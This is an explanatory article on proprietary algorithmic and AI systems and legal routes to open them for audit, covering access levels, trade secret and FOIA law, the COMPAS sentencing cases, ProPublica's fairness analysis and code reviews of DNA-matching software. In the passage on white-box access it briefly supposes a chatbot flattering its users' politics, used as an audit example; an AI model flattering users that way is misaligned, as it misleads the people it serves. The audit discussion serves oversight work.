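# Proprietary AI systems and the pressure to open them for oversight

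## What is kept secret about an AI system, and what opening it can mean

A proprietary AI system is one whose owner withholds some or all of its code, data, documentation, test results or inner workings from outsiders. Many systems that affect people's liberty, health and income are proprietary. *Access to Algorithms* (Bloch-Wehba, 2020) catalogues software that American federal, state and local agencies use to set Medicaid benefits, rate teachers, interpret DNA evidence and advise judges on bail and sentences. Private vendors supply much of this software, and when people ask how it reached a result that affects them, the government often tells them that the method is a company's property. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, raise the same difficulty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes how companies build, test and safeguard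 these models as largely opaque to the users, insurers, investors and policymakers affected by the results.

Opening an AI system means giving outsiders access to any part of it that the owner keeps secret. This access can be public or limited to a single expert in a locked room.

### Why an outsider cannot see in

In a 2016 article on machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why an outsider may be unable to tell how a system produces its results. The owner may keep the system secret, the model may be too complex for anyone to follow, including the owner's engineers, or the outsider may lack the training to understand what is disclosed. The distinction matters in practice because opening a system removes only the secrecy.

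The complexity of most modern systems comes from how they are made. In older software, a programmer writes the rules in source code, the human-readable instructions. With a learned model, a training program adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit past examples. The weights hold whatever the model has learned. The source code shows how the training ran, but does not by itself show why the model turned down a particular person. Even the weights may not explain the decision. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a thorough account of the computations inside large models among the field's open problems.

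Still, secrecy is often the only obstacle. Bloch-Wehba, writing when American agencies made little use of machine learning, blamed the opacity of their tools on privatisation and automation rather than on sophisticated methods. Many of those tools use a formula to combine the answers to a questionnaire, and a statistician who had the formula could work out a score on paper. The person being scored usually could not, and would need to find and pay an expert. Most people who have gone to court over such tools are criminal defendants, disabled people or public employees, and few of them can afford one.

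### What can be opened, and to whom

A hypothetical bank licenses a loan-scoring model from a vendor. The model uses twenty-five facts about an applicant, including income, debts, missed payments and postcode, to estimate the probability that the applicant will default. The bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above 15 per cent, and tells applicants only yes or no.

The vendor of a lending model could open much more than "the algorithm". An outsider might ask for the model's outputs on applicants the outsider chooses, the manual that describes its purpose and limits, its source code, the records of past loans used to train it, the trained weights, the logs of its decisions since, or the results of the vendor's own tests. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue for this reason that "open or closed" is the wrong question. They sort an AI system into data, model artifacts,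 source code, documentation, metadata and infrastructure, each of which an owner can open to a different degree. For example, a developer may publish a model's weights but keep the training data private. For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues add interviews with staff and records of how the company governs itself and allocates computing power.

Who gets access matters as much. A refused applicant wants the reasons for one decision. An expert in a lawsuit can examine the whole model, but only for that lawsuit. Regulators can compare several vendors and impose penalties. An auditor under contract sees what the contract allows, while vetted researchers may look for harms that nobody has asked a regulator to check. Publication gives access to all of these people, as well as to the vendor's competitors and applicants who want to game the score.

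A third-party audit is an assessment of a system or its developer by someone independent of both the developer and its customers. Usage varies on whether the developer may pay the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses "third-party" only for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, and calls a hired outsider an "external" auditor.

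### Four levels of access

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access, borrowing partly from software testing. The loan model illustrates what an inspector could learn from each.

Black-box access is the ability to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more. The inspector invents applicants and collects the answers. If two applicants differ only in postcode and only one gets the loan, the inspector has proved that postcode can decide a loan. Proving that postcode never does is harder, because twenty-five facts with only two possible values each already make more than 33 million different applicants. If the inspector submits 3,000 applicants drawn at random and finds no fault, it follows with 95 per cent confidence that the fault affects fewer than about one in a thousand applicants of the kind sampled, but it may still affect an unusual applicant whom the sample missed. The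 inspector also cannot tell the model apart from anything the bank has added after it, such as a rule that refuses everyone under 21. And a vendor that knows the test cases in advance can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the flaw.

With grey-box access the inspector gets some internal information as well, typically the probabilities behind the output. The inspector can now see that changing an applicant's address to the other side of the river raises the estimated risk of default from 11 to 14 per cent. Both figures are under the bank's cut-off, so both versions of the applicant get the loan, and a black-box test on that pair would have shown no difference. The inspector still does not know what in the model causes the increase.

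White-box access is full access to the weights, the architecture (the plan of how the model's computations connect) and the activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output). If the loan model is a simple weighted sum, the inspector can read the weight on postcode directly. If it is a neural network, the inspector can calculate which small change to an application would move the estimate most, and use that to search for failures instead of guessing. The inspector can also check whether the activations contain information that no form asked for, such as an applicant's religion. Casper and colleagues give a similar example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. If a classifier cannot recover a user's politics from the model's internal representations, that is stronger evidence against such flattery than many even-handed answers. But the weights don't show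 who chose the training data or what the vendor knew when it sold the model.

Outside-the-box access gives the inspector what surrounds a model: training data, source code, logs, internal test results, documents and staff. The loan records might include only customers the bank had already approved, which would mean the model had no examples of how rejected applicants would have repaid. A test report might show that the vendor found a higher error rate for recent immigrants and sold the model anyway. None of this material lets the inspector run the model on a new applicant, so this kind of access complements the other three and does not replace them. Researchers disagree about how much each kind of access adds to an audit. Cen and Alur accept black-box access as the minimum, while Casper and colleagues argue for considerably more.

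### What trade secret law protects

Owners who refuse access usually rely on trade secret law. The U.S. Code (2021) defines a trade secret as business, scientific or technical information of almost any form, including "programs, or codes," if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined* lists actual secrecy as a separate element.

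AI companies claim trade secrecy over nearly everything described above. In *Into Uncharted Waters*, Kilic (2024) finds that they claim it for source code, algorithms, data sets and training materials, and argues that such claims have become easier to make and harder to dispute. A patent office examines an invention before granting a patent, but no office examines a trade secret in advance, so a claim may go untested until someone pays to contest it. American law treats trade secrets as a form of intellectual property, while European law protects them without recognising an exclusive property right.

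Trade secret protection lasts only as long as the information stays secret. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide test data, the US Supreme Court stated that an owner who discloses a trade secret to the public, or to people with no duty to keep it confidential, loses the property right. It therefore matters who receives the material and on what terms. A vendor that posts the weights of its loan model online loses the secret, but it can show them to an auditor who has signed a non-disclosure agreement and keep the secret, provided the auditor doesn't disclose them.

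Casper and colleagues describe three ways to arrange such an inspection. The owner can build an interface through which auditors run their own analyses while the weights stay on the owner's servers. It can give auditors access in a secure room on its premises, or rely on contracts and professional rules like those that already bind financial auditors. None of these is completely secure (some requests through an interface would let an auditor reconstruct the weights), and they work best together. Brundage and colleagues envision a similar arrangement for frontier developers, in which auditors read confidential material and publish their conclusions.

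*Monsanto* also bears on what a legislature may demand. The company had spent more than $23.6 million on data that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It argued that the agency would be taking its property without compensation if it disclosed the data or used them to judge a rival's application. The Court's answer depended on when the data were submitted. From October 1978, companies knew from the statute that the agency could disclose health and safety data, so a company that submitted data on those terms in return for permission to sell had no claim that its property had been taken. Between October 1972 and September 1978, Congress had promised confidentiality for data that the applicant and the agency both considered trade secrets. Breaking that promise could be a taking, for which the government would owe compensation.

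Lawmakers who want AI companies to disclose test results are therefore in a stronger legal position if they announce the condition beforehand. The comparison with pesticides is imperfect, though, because a pesticide must be registered before anyone may sell it, and most AI systems in the United States need no such permission. A court would therefore have less basis for treating disclosure as part of an exchange for permission to sell.

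### When the government is the customer

A vendor's secret remains protected after a public agency buys the product. The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and its state equivalents let anyone request government records, and an agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Bloch-Wehba describes how a request for a vendor's method can fail during this process.

The record must first be one that the agency controls. In the 1990s a federal court held that a legal research database was not an agency record because the Department of Justice only licensed it from the publisher West. Even if the agency controls the record, Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades after a 1974 ruling, courts generally treated commercial information as confidential if disclosure would cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the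 government to obtain information in future. The Supreme Court dropped the harm test in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Commercial information now qualifies if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A vendor can also sue to stop a release, in a "reverse-FOIA" suit, and the prospect of one makes agencies cautious.

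Bloch-Wehba thinks courts should resist all this when the record sets out how the government itself makes decisions. Congress wrote Exemption 4 for information such as sales statistics and customer lists, which companies give the government but would not otherwise release. On this argument, a formula that determines someone's benefits is different and should be public whatever the licence says. Few courts had considered the question when the article appeared.

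A New York court has allowed a vendor to keep details of its parole risk tool secret under state law. In January 2022 Martha Rayner, a law professor at Fordham, asked the state prison department how the parole board's risk tool worked. The tool is a version of COMPAS, which the company equivant licenses to criminal justice agencies. Rayner wanted the formulas, the cut-off points between score bands, the comparison group behind the scores and any studies of the tool's accuracy. The department refused. In *Rayner v New York State Dept. of Corr. & Community Supervision* (2023) the Supreme Court in Albany County, a trial court despite its name, inspected 326 pages in private and upheld the refusal. The judge reasoned that another contractor could use equivant's formulas to supply the same tool far more cheaply, and that this was enough to make them a trade secret. The judge also held that any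 exception for the public's interest in parole would have to come from the legislature.

The outcome began to take shape in the state's contract, which, according to a footnote in the judgment, gave equivant ownership even of the changes it made to COMPAS specially for New York. A buyer can negotiate different terms. Bloch-Wehba points to a Connecticut law that forbids agencies to sign contracts impairing the public's right to records, and to a 2019 Washington State bill that would have kept non-disclosure clauses out of contracts for automated decision systems.

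### By choice, by contract, by statute, by court order

Some owners open their systems voluntarily. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model. An owner who does this chooses what to release and can decide differently about the next model.

A contract binds the owner only to what the owner agreed to. Most outside assessors of frontier models obtain non-public information through contracts, though not purchase contracts like New York's. Brundage and colleagues report that these contracts are individually negotiated and rarely public, and that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the assessors' work.

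Statutes apply to every owner in a class, whether or not anyone has complained. Cen and Alur list several, including New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which requires an independent auditor to test automated hiring tools for bias before first use and every year after. The law also requires a public summary and sets fines of up to $1,500 per instance. A statute can require an assessment without requiring the owner to open the system. California's Consumer Privacy Act, for example, requires some businesses to submit risk assessments of their data processing but lets them withhold trade secrets.

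A court order can require more disclosure than any of these, including the source code, but it serves only the parties to one case. It often comes with a protective order, which lets named people inspect confidential material and forbids them to pass it on. Bloch-Wehba calls the resulting pockets of knowledge "information silos" and gives the example of Dräger, a breathalyser maker that discloses its source code in any criminal case on these terms. Two defence experts described flaws in the code to a convention of drink-driving lawyers, many of whom had worked on cases involving it. The company sent the experts a cease-and-desist letter alleging defamation and a breach of the protective order. In Idaho, disabled people challenging the state's method of setting their Medicaid budgets turned down the state's offer of a protective order because they wanted the method disclosed to everyone in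 the programme.

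## COMPAS: a secret risk score in criminal sentencing

COMPAS, the tool that stayed closed in *Rayner*, scores people on how likely they are to commit another crime. The name stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, now called equivant, designed it to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders, and courts later began using it for bail and sentencing. Agencies had used it on more than a million people by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

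A COMPAS report contains a needs assessment, which covers matters such as housing and drug use, and a risk assessment. The risk assessment rates a person from 1 to 10 on several scales, including general and violent reoffending. Scores up to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 or more as high. The information comes from the person's criminal file and an interview, and covers 137 items, some as personal as whether the person's mother was ever arrested.

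Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret. Defendants see their scores and some of the answers behind them, but not how much each answer counts. Shortly before the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published its 2016 investigation *Machine Bias*, Northpointe told the reporters that education and employment were among the factors, but withheld the calculations. Two Northpointe representatives wrote in 2020 that every agency using the tool already had full access to its variables, logic and scoring. Rudin, Wang and Coker replied in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that the person being scored has no such access. The judges in the leading case on COMPAS also lacked it.

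### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing showed high risk on all three COMPAS scales. It also warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools. The sentence was six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

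Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of the score had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty. He said he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information but could not test the accuracy of a secret formula. He also objected that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. His best precedent was *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a plurality of the US Supreme Court found a death sentence unconstitutional because it rested partly on information that the defendant had no chance to deny or explain.

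In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments without dissent. The justices accepted that Loomis could not see how COMPAS weighed its inputs, but thought the comparison with *Gardner* imperfect because he and the judge had the same report. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers it listed about his record, such as the number of his earlier arrests, and could use other facts to argue that the score was wrong.

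The court did restrict what judges may do with a score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or let it settle whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

- the company has invoked secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores;
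- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- the comparison group is a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
- Northpointe developed the tool for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

Loomis's sentence stood. The trial judge had said it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer conceded there would have been no challenge if the judge had never mentioned the tool.

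Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, and the court had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used a defendant's sex. Loomis's lawyers believed it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed it only compared men with other men. The court upheld the use of sex anyway, reasoning that it makes the scores more accurate.

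Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect due process. The warnings give a judge reasons to distrust a score but no means of correcting it. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a defendant who has joined a new drug treatment programme. A judge who doesn't know how much the defendant's age and record added to the score cannot tell how much to subtract for the programme. The judge who sentenced Loomis used COMPAS to corroborate a view formed from Loomis's criminal history, but Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the scores as based largely on criminal history. The judge may therefore have counted the same facts twice, which only someone with the formula could check.

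### The Houston teachers

A federal court in Texas took a different view of secrecy the following year. From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which compares the growth in a teacher's students' test results with the statewide average. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its code secret from both the teachers and the district. The district did not check any of the scores, and it aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

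The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores. The district also told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual score to correct a mistake, because it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's results. Since the scores depended on one another, no teacher could verify one without the data behind all of them.

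In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas let only the procedural due process claim go forward. He dismissed the others, including the claim that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching to be rational. On due process, he relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's samples had been destroyed. An appeals court had held that they were entitled to test the samples themselves, and that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute. The district objected that due process gave the teachers no power to put SAS out of business. Smith agreed but said the remedy was to drop the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact".

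The district settled in October 2017, before the court reached a final judgment on that claim (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement by the national teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test, and paid $237,000 in legal costs.

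The two decisions can be reconciled on their facts, because the Wisconsin justices believed that the score had made no difference to the sentence, whereas Smith did not believe the district's claim that its score was only one factor among several. But they conflict on what a person needs in order to challenge a score. Being able to check the inputs and argue about the result was enough in Wisconsin but not in Houston. Bloch-Wehba finds that courts hearing challenges to automated decisions have repeatedly required public standards that the people affected can contest, which makes *Loomis* look like the outlier. Neither court ordered the owner to disclose anything, as judges have done with DNA-matching software.

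### ProPublica's outside test

By the time the Wisconsin court ruled, ProPublica had tested COMPAS without access to its formula. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) used data from Broward County, Florida, which ProPublica chose partly because the state has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office provided the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and ProPublica kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. It matched their names and birth dates to public criminal records to see who had been charged with a new offence within two years. In a random sample of 400 cases, just under 4 per cent of the matches were wrong.

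This was less than black-box access, because the reporters could only read scores that the county had already issued.

For its main comparison, ProPublica used two years of follow-up data on 7,214 people and counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk". Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of black defendants had a higher-risk score, against 23 per cent of white defendants. The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants: 48 per cent of white reoffenders had a low score, against 28 per cent of black reoffenders.

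Northpointe replied that ProPublica had applied the wrong test. It considered a score fair if black and white defendants with the same rating reoffend at about the same rate. Statisticians call this calibration when it holds at every score, and predictive parity when it holds for a label such as "higher risk". ProPublica's own figures largely support the company's claim. Among those rated higher risk, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended.

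### Why both sides could be right

The two findings can both be true, and this is almost inevitable when groups reoffend at different rates. The table shows an invented score applied to two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 51 per cent reoffend, and in group B, 39 per cent do, which are about the rates for black and white defendants in ProPublica's data. The score is equally well calibrated for both groups.

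| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 510 of 1,000 (51%) | 390 of 1,000 (39%) |
| Rated higher risk | 700 | 300 |
| Of these, reoffend | 420 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 300 | 700 |
| Of these, reoffend | 90 (30%) | 210 (30%) |
| Non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 280 of 490 (57%) | 120 of 610 (20%) |
| Reoffenders rated low risk | 90 of 510 (18%) | 210 of 390 (54%) |

A rating means the same chance of reoffending in both groups, yet a person in group A who will not reoffend is almost three times as likely to be rated higher risk as such a person in the other group. More people in group A reoffend, so a calibrated score has to rate more of them as higher risk. Four in ten of those ratings are wrong, and group A has fewer people who will not reoffend, so each of them is more likely to be wrongly rated.

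The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of higher-risk ratings that prove right, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The correct higher-risk ratings then make up *p*(1 − *m*) of the group. For each correct rating there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones. Dividing by the share who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

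$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times (1-m)$$

If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups and *p* is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the higher-risk ratings are never wrong or no reoffenders are rated higher risk. A court could equalise the error rates by setting a higher cut-off for group A, but "higher risk" would then mean something different in each group.

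Seeing the code would not have settled this argument, because the conflict follows from the reoffending rates and would arise with any imperfect score. Settling it requires a choice of values. A judge wants a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who would not reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly rated a risk. The rates themselves are also somewhat uncertain, because they count charges rather than crimes. Larson and colleagues cite researchers who studied another commercial tool and suspected that bias in the justice system may distort the measurement of "true" reoffending.

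### Lay people and a rule with two variables

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) reports a second outside test, which used the Broward data to compare the accuracy of COMPAS with that of people who had little or no experience of criminal justice. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, a later re-examination of the experiment, the researchers recruited 400 people online, showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62 per cent of the time on average, and COMPAS 65 per cent. Predicting that nobody in ProPublica's sample would reoffend would have been right 55 per cent of the time.

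Dressel and Farid also built a simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It did about as well as COMPAS.

Equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. It complained that the study had described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, when the risk score uses only six and the great majority of the items are for the needs assessment. It suspected that the researchers had developed and tested the two-variable formula on the same data, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. It also took the near-equal accuracy of the formula and COMPAS as further evidence that COMPAS works.

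The complaint about inputs is fair, though outsiders could hardly have been expected to know the number. The overfitting objection is weaker, because a formula with two variables is unlikely to overfit, and studies on several other data sets have also found simple models as accurate as complex ones. The last point is true, but it doesn't justify secrecy. If age and previous convictions predict about as well as COMPAS, a court that insisted on an open formula would lose very little accuracy.

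### Guessing at the formula

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to work out the COMPAS formula. Northpointe's guide described the violent-reoffending score as a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest and three subscales, each summarising several answers, but did not give the weights. Age and age at first arrest were the only inputs that could lower a score, so the lowest score at any given age should belong to someone with no record before the current arrest. If the guide was right, these lowest scores would form a straight line when plotted against age, but they formed a curve.

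ProPublica also reported that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, even after allowing for age, sex, previous crimes and later reoffending. That calculation depended on an assumption about how COMPAS uses age. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of age's effect from the scores, they found that the scores did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. Their result does not affect ProPublica's error rates, which come from simple counts, but they also found that a model using only age would look just as unfair by that measure.

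Their reconstruction also has gaps. They lacked all 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, which might include proxies for race, and only Northpointe could confirm their assumptions. The company replied that the equation in its guide was an informal description and that how it transforms variables was beyond the guide's scope. So nearly four years after ProPublica's article, specialists were still inferring from a scatterplot how COMPAS handles age. With black-box access, they could have submitted the same defendant's data, varying only the age, and seen how the score changed.

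Others were able to find ProPublica's mistakes because it had published its data and calculations. Northpointe found overlapping time intervals in the records of four defendants out of 10,985. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* conceded the error but maintained that it did not change the results. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a more important data-processing error in the two-year samples. Nobody outside Northpointe and its customers could check COMPAS in the same way.

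Rudin and colleagues conclude that courts should use interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow from inputs to result. One such model, produced by a machine-learning program, predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. They don't recommend that rule, but use it to show that a defendant can read such a model, dispute it and check that the court applied it correctly. They accept that trade secrets give companies a reason to invest in research, but doubt that the incentive is needed here, since academics have built equally accurate models for free. A simple risk rule would not replace the needs assessment, which Loomis never challenged.

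### Errors in a person's record

A study of thousands of scores can reveal a pattern but may not show whether one person's score is right. Rudin and colleagues found many people in the Broward data who had low scores despite long criminal histories. They could not tell whether the cause was a typing mistake, a fault in the calculation or some legitimate factor missing from the public data. They also point to documented cases in which COMPAS scored people on an incorrect criminal history, and those people had no way to correct the resulting decision. They add that Broward County was using a parole score for decisions about release before trial.

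The *Loomis* approach offers some protection, because a defendant who can see the answers can spot mistakes. But Loomis's report listed answers about his criminal record, while the formula may also draw on work, education and drug use. And a defendant who finds a mistake cannot show from the report alone whether it changed the score by a fraction of a point or raised it from low to high.

### Idaho's law

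Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) requires that the documents and data used to build or validate a pretrial risk tool be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. If a court has considered such a tool, the defendant may review all the calculations and data behind the score, somewhat like the rights to an explanation in European law. Neither the builder nor the user may invoke trade secrecy to keep the tool's documents and data out of a criminal or civil case. EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) describes the law as the first of its kind in any state. Because it took effect on 1 July 2019, a vendor that supplies a tool after that date knows the terms in advance and, on the reasoning in *Monsanto*, would probably have a weak claim to compensation.

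The original bill in the Idaho Legislature went further than the final law. It would have banned any tool not shown to be "free of bias", which it defined as predicting successfully at the same rate for protected and other groups, with errors balanced between them. If "predicting successfully" means that a higher-risk rating proves right equally often, the table above shows that this combination is impossible for groups with different reoffending rates. The final law dropped this requirement but kept the transparency provisions. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho backed the bill even though its policy director testified that such tools "cannot avoid racial bias", KTVB reported.

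The law applies only to tools that inform bail and conditions of release. A score used at sentencing, as Loomis's was, falls outside it.

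## DNA-matching software: what code review found

Idaho's legislature opened bail scores to inspection by statute, but defendants who want to inspect the software that links them to a DNA sample usually have to persuade a judge in each case. Most have failed. Reviews by experts for the few who succeeded give some idea of what reading the code can reveal.

### Why mixed samples need software

A forensic DNA profile records a person's alleles at about twenty standard places in the genome, called loci (singular "locus"). An allele is a version of the DNA at a locus, and everyone inherits one from each parent. The laboratory copies the DNA, measures the lengths of the alleles and plots them as peaks on a chart. If the sample comes from one person, an analyst can compare the chart with a suspect's profile by eye.

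DNA from a gun that several people have handled may produce five or six peaks at one locus, and the chart does not show which peaks come from the same person. In very small samples, an allele may be missing or a stray one may appear. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (Lemieux, 2025), the trial judge found that analysts working by hand can rarely interpret anything more complicated than a simple two-person mixture.

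Probabilistic genotyping software is meant for these samples. The program starts with a combination of profiles that might have produced the mixture, calculates how well it fits the peaks, changes it slightly and tries again, up to millions of times. It gives the most weight to the combinations that fit best, and uses the weights to calculate a likelihood ratio:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\text{probability of the peaks if the suspect contributed}}{\text{probability of the peaks if an unknown person contributed instead}}$$

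A likelihood ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect's DNA is in the sample, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. At a single locus, the ratio can be simply the probability that the software gives the suspect's pair of alleles, divided by the share of the population with that pair. Cybergenetics, the Pittsburgh company that makes TrueAllele, gives an example in which a rival program assigned a probability of 24 per cent to a pair found in 5.4 per cent of white Americans. The ratio at that locus is 24 ÷ 5.4, or about 4.4.

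The program then multiplies the ratios from all the loci, so small differences grow quickly. Suppose ten loci all had these figures, and two other programs, with different assumptions about how often alleles go missing, gave the suspect's pair a lower probability.

| Probability given to the suspect's pair | Ratio at one locus | Ratio over ten loci |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 4.4 | about 3 million |
| 12% | 2.2 | about 2,900 |
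| 5% | 0.93 | about 0.46 |

Every row describes the same sample, but a jury would hear overwhelming evidence against the suspect from the first program, much weaker evidence from the second, and slight evidence in the suspect's favour from the third.

DNA-matching programs can produce very different results from the same evidence. In one drug case, TrueAllele produced a likelihood ratio of 1 in 1.2 million, strongly suggesting that the defendant had not touched a package, while STRmix, its main competitor, produced only 1 in 24 for the same item. Results also depend on the analyst's choices. A poster from Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele and so has an interest in criticising STRmix, reports that adjusting the height at which STRmix starts to count a peak changed its ratio by twelve orders of magnitude in one sample. Analysts must also tell the program how many people contributed DNA.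 *Variation in Assessments of Suitability and Number of Contributors for DNA Mixtures* (2023) found that laboratories following their own procedures got that number right 79 per cent of the time. Most of the mistakes were overestimates, which tend to distort the ratio less than underestimates do.

Keith Inman, a defence expert in *Caneiro*, explained that with a likelihood ratio of 10,000, about one unrelated person in 10,000 would fit the sample as well as the suspect does. In a city of eight million, that is 800 people. The ratio is not the probability that the suspect left the DNA, and it does not indicate how or when the DNA got there.

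### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's medical examiner developed its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in about 1,350 criminal cases from 2011 to 2017, according to ProPublica. The laboratory was public, but it kept the source code secret and persuaded courts to deny defence lawyers' requests for it.

In July 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge in Manhattan, became the first to order the laboratory to hand over the code. ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports that she considered the code relevant at least to a *Daubert* hearing, where a judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury. She restricted access with a protective order.

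The defence expert, Nathan Adams, found a function that discarded some of the DNA data in some circumstances. *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* states that the function contradicted the method the laboratory had described in testimony, journal articles and conference talks, and that nobody outside the laboratory had known about it. Researchers later found that the function had dropped data in 104 of 439 samples, and that this tended to favour including people whose DNA was not in the sample.

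Supporters of FST cited validation, which means running a program on mixtures from known people and checking the answers. New Jersey prosecutors argued that the laboratory had validated FST internally and that New York's state regulators had approved it. According to Midpage's summary of *State v. Rochat* (2022), an appeals court held that the state had not clearly shown that scientists generally accepted either FST or the laboratory's technique for very small samples, and it reversed the defendant's convictions. Validation also does not address part of what Adams found, because it can show how often a program gets known mixtures right but not whether the program follows the method its owner has described to a court.

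Caproni lifted the protective order in October 2017 at ProPublica's request. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* quotes a defence lawyer, Christopher Flood, who expected that everyone with an FST report could now find out how inaccurate it was. ProPublica put the code online, but by then the laboratory had replaced FST with STRmix.

### STRmix's list of its own faults

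Two government-linked forensic institutes in New Zealand and South Australia developed STRmix, and at least 120 American laboratories use it. Its makers publish a *Summary of miscodes*, which describes fifteen coding faults that affected the likelihood ratio and identifies the versions that contained them.

Most of the STRmix faults had small effects. Three of them usually changed the likelihood ratio by less than a factor of ten, and one had no detectable effect in several trials. The best-known fault came to light in December 2014, when Queensland's health department raised a problem with a case. The makers re-examined every potentially affected case in Australia and New Zealand. They report that very few ratios changed outside Queensland and that they know of no one the fault wrongly linked to a sample. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny*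 (2021) reports that STRmix bugs affected 60 cases in Australia. The makers say press coverage of the Queensland fault contained errors, but their summary doesn't give a total.

Another fault could occur when the program tried more than about 2.15 billion combinations. The count could exceed the space set aside for it and corrupt the result. The developers had fixed this in one series of versions, then accidentally undid the fix while making the code more efficient. When the fault occurred, the program usually stopped with an error message. In the few runs that finished, the ratio was typically too low, and the program could wrongly exclude someone who had contributed DNA.

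Defence experts in *Caneiro*, a murder case with four victims, read the code for both versions of STRmix that the laboratories had used. They examined version 2.5.11 in 2022 and version 2.8.0 in 2024, under separate protective orders. Adams, who had found the hidden function in FST, spent three days with the first version but could not get it to run. Lemieux criticised him for not asking the developers for help and gave his evidence little weight.

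A second expert, Paul Martin, read parts of both versions and called the code professional and well written. But he was concerned that version 2.5.11 lacked a check, present in version 2.8.0, for numbers too large for their allotted space. The makers' own list shows the overflow fault in every version from 2.4 to 2.7.0, so his concern was justified. Martin said he had been assessing the general quality of the code, not looking for bugs.

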